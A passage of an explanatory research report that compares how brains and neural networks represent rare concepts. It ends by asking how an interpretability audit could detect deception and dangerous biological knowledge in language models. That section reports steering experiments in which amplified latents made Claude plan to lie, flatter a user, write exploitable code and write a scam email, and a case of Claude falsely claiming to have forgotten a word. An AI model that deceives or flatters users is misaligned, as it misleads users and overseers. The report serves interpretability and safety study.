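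Some goals do lead to weaker responses to rare stimuli. If the population maximises the average of (d²g)^0.1 instead of the logarithm, adding precision where it is already high helps more than it would under the logarithm. By the general formula, a stimulus 1,000 times rarer then gets about 7,200 times fewer cells, each with about 7 times lower gain. The theory therefore predicts strong responses to rare stimuli only for certain goals. Ganguli and Simoncelli reported preliminary evidence that several sensory systems fit the goal of conveying the most information, for which the theory predicts equal gain.

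The result is also different for neurons that respond to everything above some level, as many do with loudness. Under both main goals, the predicted gain of such a neuron is inversely proportional to the probability of a stimulus above that level. A neuron that responds only to the loudest thousandth of sounds could have 1,000 times the gain of one that responds to almost every sound. These neurons are more like a concept detector, which is silent until its concept appears.

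These results all concern a continuous quantity and don't carry over directly to a list of concepts. A neuron that prefers one orientation also responds to similar ones, but concepts such as hafnium and phishing don't lie on a scale with values in between. Yerxa, Kee and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli*, showed that density should still be proportional to probability when a stimulus has several dimensions and the goal is to convey the most information. But they too assumed a smooth space, with density and gain changing slowly from one neuron's range to the next.

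The approximation also fails when a stimulus is so rare that it would get less than one neuron. When the goal is to convey the most information, each of N neurons covers about 1/N of the probability. With a million neurons, a stimulus that occurs once in a billion times would get a thousandth of a neuron, so it has to share one with neighbouring stimuli that together are about 1,000 times as common. This resembles the inverse rule for dictionaries, but that may be a coincidence, since dictionaries have a different training objective.

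### Adding importance

The account so far weights a stimulus only by how often it occurs, and several neuroscientists have argued that this is not enough. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (2006) points out that maximising information ignores what an animal does with that information. Grasshoppers' primary hearing cells, for example, don't respond equally well to all types of environmental sound. In their review *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (2026), Koren and Panzeri write that efficient codes should favour stimuli that are frequent or highly relevant to behaviour.

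Importance can enter the theory as a weight. Ganguli and Simoncelli did not include one, so what follows is only an illustration. Let w(s) be the importance of a stimulus, and let the population maximise

∫ w(s) p(s) log(d(s)² g(s)) ds

with the same two budgets. An extra neuron at s now adds 2wp/d, which has to be equal everywhere, so d is proportional to wp. Extra gain adds wp/g and still costs p, so g is proportional to w. A stimulus that matters more gets more cells and a stronger response from each. The threshold is proportional to

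1 / (p w^(3/2))

A stimulus that is 1,000 times rarer than another but 100 times as important gets a tenth as many cells, each with 100 times the gain, and the thresholds for the two stimuli are equal. The last row of the table also shows this. If the rare stimulus is 1,000 times as important, it gets as many cells as the common one, each with 1,000 times the gain. No real neuron could vary its firing rate that much, but the model has no upper limit on gain.

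The effect can be similar when some mistakes matter more than others. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (2023) considers codes in which precision is proportional to a power q of a stimulus's probability. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's model, q = 2 maximizes information and q = ½ minimizes the average squared threshold. Lowering q moves resources from common stimuli to rare ones, which helps when stimuli carry rewards, because an error on a rare stimulus is unlikely but can lose a large reward.

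Once efficient coding accounts for importance, it can justify giving a rare stimulus many resources. But it can also justify almost any other allocation if a theorist chooses the importance weight w after seeing the data. The extended theory makes a testable prediction only when someone can measure importance independently, for example from the rewards in an experiment.

### Rare features in superposition

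A layer of a neural network divides up dimensions instead of cells, and superposition lets many features share them. The toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 already included importance. As Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, training minimises a weighted reconstruction error

Σᵢ ωᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, f̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it, and ωᵢ is an importance that the researchers choose. If the network drops a feature that has strength 1 on a share p of inputs, the average cost is about ωp. A feature 1,000 times rarer is therefore just as costly to drop if it is 1,000 times as important.

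Scherlis and colleagues described the competition between features in terms of capacity. Bereska and colleagues report that, in this account, the importance of features helps explain which of them end up sharing neurons. Shi and colleagues define the capacity of a feature with direction wᵢ as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature that is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the earlier example of three directions 120° apart, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so giving one feature a dimension to itself leaves less capacity for the others.

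If a layer of 4,096 dimensions represented a billion features, their average capacity would be at most about 0.000004. Whether so little capacity is enough for a rare concept depends on how the network reads the feature back.

### Linear and thresholded readouts

Suppose K features with strength 1 are active on a token, and their directions are spread almost at random over m dimensions. The squared overlap between two such directions averages 1/m, so the readout of any other feature contains noise with variance of about K/m. With m = 4,096 and K = 25, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.078. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same variance estimate, multiplied by the average squared strength of the active features.

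Now take a feature that is present with strength 1 on a share p of tokens. A linear readout multiplies the dot product by a constant c. It lets noise through on every token but has a signal to report only on a share p of them, so its average squared error is

p(1 − c)² + c²K/m

This is lowest at

c = p / (p + K/m)

The best c is about 0.94 for a feature present on one token in ten, so the readout is nearly faithful, but it is about 0.00000016 for a feature present on one token in a billion. The best linear readout of the rarer feature is practically zero even when the feature is present, so a network limited to linear readouts would gain almost nothing by storing it.

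A thresholded readout reports the feature only when the dot product exceeds some value θ. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that noise alone exceeds the threshold is at most

exp(−θ²m / 2K)

With θ = 0.5, this is exp(−20.5), or about one in a billion. The exact figure for normal noise is about one in 13 billion. The chance of missing the feature is the same, since noise would have to push the readout from 1 to below 0.5.

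Storing the feature is worthwhile if it removes more error than its false alarms add. For example, a ReLU readout that subtracts 0.5 and outputs any positive remainder reduces the squared error from 1 to about 0.25 when the concept occurs. If the concept occurs on one token in a billion, this lowers the average error by about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per token. False alarms add only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, because they are very rare and barely exceed the threshold. The feature also interferes with other features, but only on the few tokens where it is active.

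The threshold thus removes the disadvantage of being rare, provided that few features are active at once. The false-alarm rate rises steeply with K:

| Active features (K) | Standard deviation of the noise | False alarms, upper bound | False alarms, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.078 | 1 in 780 million | 1 in 13 billion |
| 50 | 0.11 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,500 |
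| 300 | 0.27 | 1 in 5.5 | 1 in 31 |

On an average token, Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents, so the last row could be the realistic one. But the formula assumes that all active features are equally strong. If 20 of the 300 have strength 1 and the other 280 have strength 0.13, together they make about as much noise as 25 features of strength 1. The concept's own strength matters just as much. If the threshold is half the concept's strength, a concept 3.5 times as strong as the other active features would be as easy to read among 300 of them as a concept of equal strength would be among 25.

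The best threshold rises only slowly as a feature becomes rarer. For features that are all equally frequent, Guo and colleagues derive a threshold of about √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations of the noise. That is 3.7 standard deviations for a feature that appears on one token in 1,000 and 6.4 for a feature that appears on one in a billion. The threshold of 0.5 used above is also 6.4 standard deviations when K is 25. If the formula also holds for one rare feature among common ones, a millionfold drop in frequency raises the threshold by a factor of only about 1.7.

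Rare concepts also interfere little with one another. A billion concepts that each occur once in a billion tokens add an average of one active feature per token, so almost all the noise comes from common features.

The weakest assumption is that the active features are unrelated to the rare one. Suppose the direction for a dangerous laboratory technique overlaps by 0.6 with the direction for virology. Any passage about virology then produces a readout of about 0.6 for the technique, which is above the threshold even if the passage never mentions the technique. A single threshold can't correct for this, though a more elaborate readout could subtract the virology signal. False alarms for dangerous concepts may therefore come mostly from related harmless concepts, at a rate far above one in a billion.

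### When a network runs out of room

Guo and colleagues also worked out when a network stops storing every feature. They trained toy networks with 10,000 features, all equally common and equally important, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with lengths near zero. As the researchers widened the network, the stored group grew until it included everything. The width at which this happens is roughly

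m* ≈ K log(n/K)

where n is the number of features and K is the average number active. The formula holds up to a constant factor, which the researchers' simplest approximation puts at 1 for the strengths they used. It gives 265 for their networks, which in practice stored every feature from a width of about 350.

The total number of features appears only inside the logarithm. With K = 25, going from 10 million features to a billion raises the critical width from about 320 to about 440. Keeping a billion features but raising K to 300 increases it to about 4,500, more than the 4,096 dimensions in the example. Whether a layer of that size has room for its rarest features therefore depends far more on how many features are active at once than on the total number.

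Rarity matters more when a network is too narrow to store every feature. When Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with unequal frequencies, such networks were more likely to store the common features. In their approximation, a network adds features in order of frequency as it widens, with the rarest last. Unequal frequencies also increased the width needed to store every feature.

The rare features that the network stored were not much weaker than the common ones. The common features had slightly shorter directions and, by the researchers' analysis, received less interference. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, described earlier, the common features had longer directions than the rare ones, but the rare features that were stored were again not much weaker.

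In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the most common feature was only about six times as common as the rarest. Concepts in text can differ in frequency by a factor of many millions, so applying the results to text is a very long extrapolation. The toy networks also trained on new random inputs at each of 30,000 steps and reached a stable loss. The theory describes the best arrangement of features, which a network trained on limited data may never reach.

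Subject to those limits, the theory predicts that a network will represent a rare concept coarsely or in dimensions it shares with other features, but not with a weak signal. The concept can share nearly all its dimensions and still give a clear signal when it occurs. This requires a non-linear readout, few strongly active features, little overlap with common related concepts, and enough training for the network to learn the feature.

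### What gradient descent learns first

The last of these conditions may be the hardest for a rare concept to meet. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether learning alone could produce a bias towards common features, even when cells and spikes are not in short supply. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

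In three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs (VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer), slightly rotating a striped pattern changed the network's activity most when the stripes were near vertical or horizontal, the most common orientations in natural images. The effect was stronger in deeper layers. Networks with random weights did not show this bias, but humans and many other animals do.

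To test the cause, Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on images rotated by 45°. These networks became less sensitive near vertical and horizontal and more sensitive near the diagonals, but they kept some of the original pattern. The researchers traced part of what remained to how some networks combine neighbouring points on a rectangular grid.

Colour gave a cleaner test than orientation, because a grid should not favour any hue. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that occur more often in ImageNet. When the researchers shifted every hue in the training images by 90° around the colour wheel, the sensitivity shifted too. This is good evidence that the statistics of the training data cause the bias, at least for simple visual properties. However, hue and orientation are continuous, and even their rarest values are far more common than a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

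The explanation comes from a much simpler network, which is trained to reproduce images by multiplying them by a matrix of weights. The network could copy its input perfectly, since there is no noise and it has enough units. Even so, gradient descent learned the components of the images one at a time, starting with those that varied most. The network would become equally sensitive to all of them only after infinite training.

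A small calculation shows how slow this can be for a rare feature. Suppose each feature has its own perpendicular direction and a one-layer network starts with all its weights at zero. After training for a time t, in suitable units, the network reproduces a share

1 − exp(−vt)

of a feature whose strength has variance v. A feature that is present with strength a on a small share p of inputs has a variance of about pa². One that is 1,000 times rarer than another therefore takes 1,000 times as long to learn, unless it is about 32 times as strong. By the time the network reproduces 99% of the common feature, it reproduces less than 0.5% of the rare one.

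If a network stopped training early, rarity would make its response to the feature weak, even if it had plenty of room to store the feature. The capacity theory predicts a strong signal because it assumes that training has finished.

The better prediction for a language model depends on the amount of training text and the training method. In 10 trillion tokens, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 10,000 times, which may be enough to learn it. Optimisers such as Adam also narrow the gap in learning speed between common and rare concepts. But features in superposition don't have perpendicular directions, so updates for common features could disturb a rare feature's direction between its occurrences. The calculation covers only a linear network, so it doesn't show which of these effects is stronger.

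### Importance for the loss and importance for safety

In the toy model, researchers choose the importance of each feature. Nobody chooses it during a language model's initial training, so a feature's importance is how much it improves the model's next-token predictions on the tokens where it is active.

Suppose a feature for one step in preparing a pathogen reduces the prediction loss by 5 units on one token in a billion. Its average benefit is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per token. A feature for some detail of punctuation that reduces the loss by only 0.01, but on one token in 100, has an average benefit of 10⁻⁴, so training favours it by a factor of 20,000. A safety researcher might assign the pathogen feature an enormous w, but the network trains on a loss without that weight.

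The analogy with animals is weakest here. Natural selection could build something like w into an animal's nervous system, because an animal that fails to notice a rare predator may die. But a network's predictions get only slightly worse on a few tokens if it fails to represent a rare danger.

The two kinds of importance can still coincide. Technical instructions are hard to predict without knowing the subject, so a feature for dangerous knowledge might greatly reduce the loss on each of the few tokens where it applies. Later training can also change the weights. If developers train a model to refuse requests about pathogens, such requests become more common in its training data, and recognising them helps the model give the answer that training rewards. This would favour representing the general topic of a dangerous request much more than representing each technique separately, since one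 refusal can cover them all.

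## How brains encode rare concepts and how recordings missed them

Efficient-coding theory mostly predicts that a brain will represent a rare concept with few cells, but not with a faint signal. Recordings from people with epilepsy broadly fit this prediction. These recordings could also easily miss a concept, because in each session researchers could show only about 100 pictures and record a few dozen of the roughly one billion cells in the region studied.

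### Sparse coding and the cost of a spike

Olshausen and Field (1996) produced the classic model of sparse coding in the visual cortex. As Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) explain in *Binary Sparse Codes*, the model rebuilds a small patch x of a natural image from a dictionary D and a list of strengths z, by making this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term is λ times the sum of the strengths' absolute values. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same objective, and differs mainly in that it calculates the strengths in a single pass, while Olshausen and Field's method searches for the best strengths for each patch. After training, the dictionary's units represented edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that activate simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Edges are common in natural images, so this result supports sparse coding of common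 features but provides little evidence about rare concepts.

The brain's limited energy supply is another reason to expect sparse activity, because neurons signal with brief electrical impulses, or spikes, that use a lot of energy. Ramos and colleagues describe two estimates of how many neurons can be active at once. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) put the limit at about 15% of the brain's neurons, while Lennie (2003) put it at well under 1% for the cortex.

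These energy limits apply to average activity, and a strong response to something rare adds very little to that average. The limits therefore explain why few cells are active at any moment, but they don't imply that rare concepts produce weak responses.

### Cells that respond to one person

Clear examples of strong, specific responses come from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Fine wires picked up spikes from nearby cells, and software sorted the spikes by shape into units. Each unit was either one cell or several that the software could not separate.

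Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures produced a response, and later showed several different pictures of the same people and things. They counted a response only if a unit fired at least two spikes and exceeded its usual level by five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those units responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average.

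One unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and to none of the other 80 pictures. It averaged nearly five spikes in 0.3 seconds for Aniston, compared with 0.02 spikes in the 0.7 seconds before a picture appeared. Another unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. This suggests the response depended on what the patient thought the picture showed.

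In total, 51 units responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Neuroscientists now call such units concept cells. The share of units that count as selective depends heavily on the test. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* puts concept cells at about 2% of units. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, 45% of hippocampal units count as selective, but a unit only had to respond more strongly to one picture than to the others in that experiment.

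Concept cells' responses are close to all-or-nothing. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed each picture 30 times to compare responses to different pictures of the same person. When a unit responded to two such pictures, its response strength differed significantly in only 20% of cases. Most other pictures left the unit at its resting level. This pattern is much like the thresholded readout described earlier.

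### From a few dozen cells to a billion

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimates how sparse this code is from recordings of 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. The measure of sparseness is *a*, the share of all stimuli to which a cell responds. On average, this is also the share of cells that respond to one stimulus.

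A single cell reveals little about a. Suppose it responds to r of S pictures, and that every value of a was equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each value is now proportional to

a^r (1 − a)^(S − r)

The average of this distribution is (r + 1)/(S + 2), so the estimate for a cell that responds to none of 100 pictures is about 1%, even though the cell might respond to one thing in a thousand, or to nothing.

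Waydo and colleagues instead derived a distribution for each session as a whole, and averaged the 34 results. They assumed that each cell either responds or doesn't, that cells respond independently, and that all cells share the same a. The estimate depended on how far above its usual level a unit had to fire:

| Threshold for a response | Most likely a | Average a | 95% likely to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
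| 5 standard deviations | 0.23% | 0.54% | 1.4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.70% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

They concluded that a, the fraction of neurons that a typical stimulus activates, was probably between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, a typical stimulus would activate about 5 million of the region's roughly one billion neurons. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

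The recordings rule out the simplest model, in which each cell responds to exactly one object. If each cell responded to one object in 10,000, an average session would have had about 0.4 responsive units, but the researchers found 7.9 at the stricter threshold.

Recordings can still miss a concept. In an average session, only about 16 of the 88 pictures produced a response in any recorded unit. If the 0.54% estimate is right, a typical picture among the other 72 activated millions of cells, but the researchers weren't recording any of them.

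Waydo and colleagues called their estimate an upper bound for two reasons. Many cells near an electrode are silent throughout a session, so they never enter the data. The pictures also showed people and places that the patients knew, which may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. However, the estimate could also be too low, because some unresponsive cells may have nothing to do with representing objects. When the researchers left out half of the unresponsive cells, the average estimates rose to 0.9% and 1.8%.

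Waydo and colleagues' own check of the model also points to a problem. With a at 0.54%, the model predicted 15.9 responsive units in an average session, twice the 7.9 they found. But an average of 16.4 pictures produced a response, close to the predicted 17.9, so each responsive unit must have responded to at least two pictures on average, rather than the predicted 1.3. They considered the overall agreement very good, but the mismatch suggests that some cells respond much more readily than others.

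### Two populations of cells

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this possibility on recordings that Mormann and colleagues had published. The hippocampal data covered 1,194 units and an average of 97 pictures per session. Suppose the cells belong to several populations, and population i makes up a share fᵢ of the cells and responds to a share αᵢ of the pictures. If N is the number of units and S the number of pictures, the expected number of units that respond to exactly k pictures is

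N Σᵢ fᵢ C(S, k) αᵢ^k (1 − αᵢ)^(S − k)

where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from S. Magyar and Collins fitted three versions of this model. The table compares the recorded counts with the counts that follow from their rounded results.

| Pictures a unit responded to | Recorded units | One population | One active, one silent | Two active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
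| 1 | 113 | 235 | 90 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 57 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 |

A model with one population of cells fits badly because it predicts too many units that respond once and almost none that respond three times or more. Adding silent cells helps, but a model with two active populations fits best. In that model, 6–7% of the cells (the paper gives both figures) respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 93–94% respond to about 0.1%. χ², a standard measure of misfit, is 510 for one population, 20 with silent cells added, and 2.3 for two active populations. A correct model would score about 2 to 4.

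A cell that responds to 0.1% of pictures has only a 9% chance of responding to at least one of 97. Measuring one cell's rate directly would take thousands of pictures. Magyar and Collins could estimate the rate for the whole group because they had about 1,120 such cells and 97 pictures, which gave about 109,000 opportunities for a response.

The calculation starts with the units that responded two or more times, nearly all of which belong to the more active population. Their numbers determine that population's size and response rate, which in turn imply that about 14 of its units should have responded exactly once. But 113 units did. The other 99 or so must come from the quiet group, which gives a rate of

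99 / (1,120 × 97) ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.1%. Nobody can tell which of the 113 units belong to which group, but the group's average is still fairly well determined.

The average does not show how responses are distributed within the quiet group. The same formula would fit the counts at least as well if about 455 cells responded to 0.3% of pictures and about 665 never responded. So the analysis is good evidence that most cells respond very rarely, but it doesn't show that every quiet cell eventually responds to something.

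The two-population model also fitted the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input, but it fitted the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly. Many units contain more than one cell, which makes individual cells look more active than they are. When Magyar and Collins assumed that two thirds of the units contained two cells each, their estimate of the quiet population in the hippocampus rose to 96% of cells, and its estimated response rate fell to 0.06%.

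Even this rate is too high for one cell per concept. If a person knows a million concepts, counting individual memories, and only one is active at a time, a cell that responds to 0.06% of them responds to 600. Concepts can still be distinct without cells of their own, because unrelated concepts share few cells. If the first fit for the hippocampus held for all billion cells in the region, each concept would activate about 2.5 million cells, and two unrelated concepts would share only about 40,000. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) found in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* that cells responding to several concepts usually respond to related ones, so related concepts probably share more cells.

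### Cells that electrodes miss

These estimates include only cells that researchers detected. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, researchers should be able to identify about 100 neurons near an electrode, but they usually report fewer than ten. Shoham, O'Connor and Segev (2006) argued that many of the missing cells rarely or never fire, and compared them to dark matter, a comparison Olah later made for rare features. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* cites their work as suggesting that more than 90% of cortical neurons are silent.

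Recordings missed cells that rarely fire partly because researchers used to advance a single electrode slowly through the cortex until they found vigorous spiking. Spike-sorting software adds to this bias towards fast-firing cells. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP* notes that these programs need tens of spikes from a cell to recognise it as a separate unit.

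*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (2014), a review by Rey, Ison and colleagues, describes a recording in which one wire picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Only about 1% of them came from a cell that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal. About a fifth of those spikes, or roughly 35, occurred around the times when the picture appeared. Before the spikes were sorted by cell, the other cells' spikes hid this response completely.

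If researchers detect only a tenth of the cells and the rest never respond, Waydo and colleagues' estimate falls from 0.54% to 0.054%, and the number of active cells falls from 5 million to about 500,000. But the undetected cells aren't necessarily silent, because the electrode may have damaged the tissue around it or the probe's material may have blocked some signals.

Methods that don't depend on spikes can separate these explanations. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* describes recordings from part of the hippocampus in exploring rats. The researchers placed a fine electrode beside individual cells, which let them find cells that weren't firing. Of 190 recordings, 163 were from silent neurons. A small injected current readily made such cells fire, so they were not dead or damaged. This is strong evidence that electrodes that detect cells by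 their spikes can miss most of the cells in an area, though other areas may have fewer silent cells. *A Detailed Data-Driven Network Model of Prefrontal Cortex Reproduces Key Features* adds that calcium imaging, which detects activity with light, also often reveals many mostly silent neurons.

Some evidence suggests the older recordings were not badly biased in every respect. In the primary visual cortex, single electrodes showed that about 75% of neurons in certain layers respond to a fairly narrow range of line angles. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* cites similar results from permanently implanted arrays, which don't favour fast-firing cells. But this comparison covers only cells that fire at least sometimes, because implanted arrays, like single electrodes, miss cells that never fire.

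### Whether quiet cells matter

A silent cell may be spare capacity, or it may respond to an input that nobody has presented. Magyar and Collins point out that a cell that responds little to famous faces might respond readily to music. How quiet a cell seems therefore depends partly on which stimuli researchers choose.

Cells can also carry information without an obvious response. In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, Insanally, Carcea and colleagues trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port after one tone but not after others. Of 177 cells in two areas of the cortex, 60% showed no clear change in average firing rate after the tones or as the rat prepared to respond. Researchers normally leave such cells out of their analysis.

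Insanally and colleagues looked at the time between spikes instead. For each cell, they estimated how often each interval occurred after the target tone and after the other tones. On a new trial, they started with even odds that the rat had heard the target and updated the odds after every interval. In one cell, intervals of 50 to 100 milliseconds suggested the target, while shorter or longer ones suggested another tone. The evidence from one cell could be weak, with the estimated probability reaching only 61% in an example trial, but groups of cells provided stronger evidence. In the frontal cortex, cells with no obvious response coordinated their timing when the rat chose correctly, but not when it made a mistake.

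That link to the rats' choices suggests, but doesn't prove, that these cells contribute to behaviour. Temporarily shutting down either area made the rats perform worse, but this affected all the cells there, including those with obvious responses. The study shows that a detector based on average firing rates can miss useful information. It doesn't show what nearly silent cells do, because the cells without obvious responses were not silent.

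### Importance and familiarity

Under efficient-coding theory, an important concept can have more cells than its frequency alone would justify. Recordings from patients seem to fit this. Rey, Ison and colleagues report in their review that cells in the medial temporal lobe were most likely to respond to pictures of the patients themselves, their relatives and the researchers working with them, followed by pictures of celebrities and then strangers. They inferred from this that more cells encode people who matter more to the patient.

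But people also see their relatives often. Christof Koch, who worked on the 2005 study, told Scientific American that cells become specific for familiar things, such as family and celebrities, that "you see frequently". Landi and colleagues (2021) found cells in the temporal pole of monkeys that respond to familiar faces. Frequency could therefore explain much of the pattern, even if the brain gives no extra weight to importance.

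The patients had not met the researchers before their hospital stay, so a lifetime of exposure can't explain the responses to them, though frequent recent contact could. Another patient's cell responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton about a month before their wedding. The patient later reported no particular interest in the royal family, but the wedding was widely covered in the news. To separate importance from frequency, researchers would need to compare people or things that a patient had encountered equally often but cared about to different degrees.

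Threats are a better test, because an animal may meet a predator very rarely. Laboratory mice often flee or freeze when a dark disc expands overhead, as if a bird of prey were diving at them, even if they have never seen one. They must have inherited a circuit for detecting looming objects, which suggests that natural selection can make up for a lack of experience. But the behaviour doesn't show how many cells the circuit uses, and detecting an expanding shadow is much simpler than recognising deception. There is little such evidence for human concepts. *A theory of the brain* mentions a human neuron that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. It might have represented danger, but a single cell can't show that the brain gives threats extra resources.

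### How far the comparison with networks goes

In both networks and brains, methods that rely on activity undercount units that are seldom active. A latent can seem dead after too little text, just as a cell can seem silent after 100 pictures. The sample may not have included anything the unit responds to. Pooling many quiet units might also help in an audit, because it can show that rare responses exist even when the units can't be measured separately.

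Most of the practical obstacles to recording from a brain don't exist in a neural network. Waydo and colleagues recorded about 42 units per session out of a billion neurons, while an auditor with access to a model can record every number in every activation vector, including those of units that are rarely active. Recording also doesn't damage the network, whereas electrodes can damage brain tissue. The auditor can run millions of passages through the model and repeat any of them exactly. Patients have limited time, and Rey, Ison and colleagues found that concept cells responded less with each repetition, levelling off after about 15.

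The energy argument doesn't carry over well to artificial networks either. A brain uses energy for each spike, but in an ordinary network, multiplying by zero takes as much computation as multiplying by any other number, so there is no similar pressure on individual units to stay inactive. Interference, rather than energy use, favours sparse features in a network.

A concept cell can be informative by itself, but an auditor with a complete recording of a network can still miss a concept if they don't know its direction. Even a perfect readout can't detect a concept that never occurs in the text the auditor runs through the model.

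## How rare deception and dangerous knowledge are in language models

Some of the concepts auditors care about are probably not rare, contrary to what the worry about rare concepts assumes. Stories about liars are common in a language model's pretraining text, although hardly any of the model's own lies appear there. Few documents contain instructions for modifying a pathogen, but those documents consist mostly of ordinary biology.

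### Deception as a topic

Templeton and colleagues expected a model trained on varied text to learn about deception, because it would have read "countless stories of humans betraying each other". They did not count the stories, but their dictionaries allow a rough guess at how often such concepts occur. By the inverse rule, a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens has roughly even odds of having a latent in the smallest dictionary. That dictionary had latents for secrecy, insincere praise, honesty and inner conflict. The largest one also had latents for manipulating people, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and treacherous turns, in which someone cooperates only until they have the upper hand.

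If the rule holds for concepts like deception and dangerous knowledge, most of them probably appear far more often than once in a billion tokens. But the researchers tested the rule only on things with names, and they found the latents for these concepts by looking for them, so this estimate could be very wrong for any one concept.

To check that the latents affect what Claude 3 Sonnet writes, Templeton and colleagues held some of them at several times their highest observed strength:

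| Latent | Strength, as a multiple of the highest observed | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Insincere praise | 5 | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have coined an old saying |
| Security flaws in code | 5 | Wrote a program with a memory error that attackers could exploit |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |

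These strengths never occurred naturally in the researchers' text, so the experiment shows that the latents can cause the behaviour, but not that they do so in ordinary use. The researchers also warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. Deception is a common topic, so a latent for it is easy to find, but it makes a poor alarm because it will usually be responding to a story or a news report.

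### The model's own deception

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so the text had no examples of Claude deceiving a user in that format. Some latents learned from this text still activated when Claude said something untrue.

The researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said that it had, although it can't forget a word that remains in the text it is processing. Just before this reply, a latent for inner conflict was active. This latent normally responds to passages about people facing a dilemma. When the researchers held it at twice its highest observed strength, Claude repeated the word and said that it could not forget. Strengthening a latent for honesty also produced a truthful answer.

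This suggests that concepts learned from common stories about people can reveal something about a model's own rare behaviour. If so, an auditor might not need a dictionary trained on the model's lies. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and Claude may have misunderstood its own abilities rather than meant to deceive. Deception probes also perform poorly on models trained to lie, which suggests that such transfer is unreliable.

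The rate of a model's own deception also depends on the situation. This prompt reliably produced a false claim, but the rate could be tiny in everyday use.

### Dangerous knowledge in the training data

Studies that remove dangerous material from training data come closest to measuring how common it is. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. To find these documents, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 texts on the subject. They then filtered out every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text.

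Dangerous knowledge is much rarer than that. The terms included ordinary scientific words such as "pathogen", and the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A trained classifier then reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and cleared nearly half, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Even the documents still flagged were mostly a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because the study targeted knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

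The filtering worked well at removing factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with four-choice questions, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they also used a harder version in which the model never sees the four options together. The filtered models scored about chance on that version, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge or common sense. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

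However, the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. They lacked particular facts but knew enough general biology to understand them. Such a model might represent a dangerous procedure while reading about it, even if it could not recall the procedure unaided.

Anthropic's own filtering study had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find and remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on related multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The share of above-chance performance that remained was

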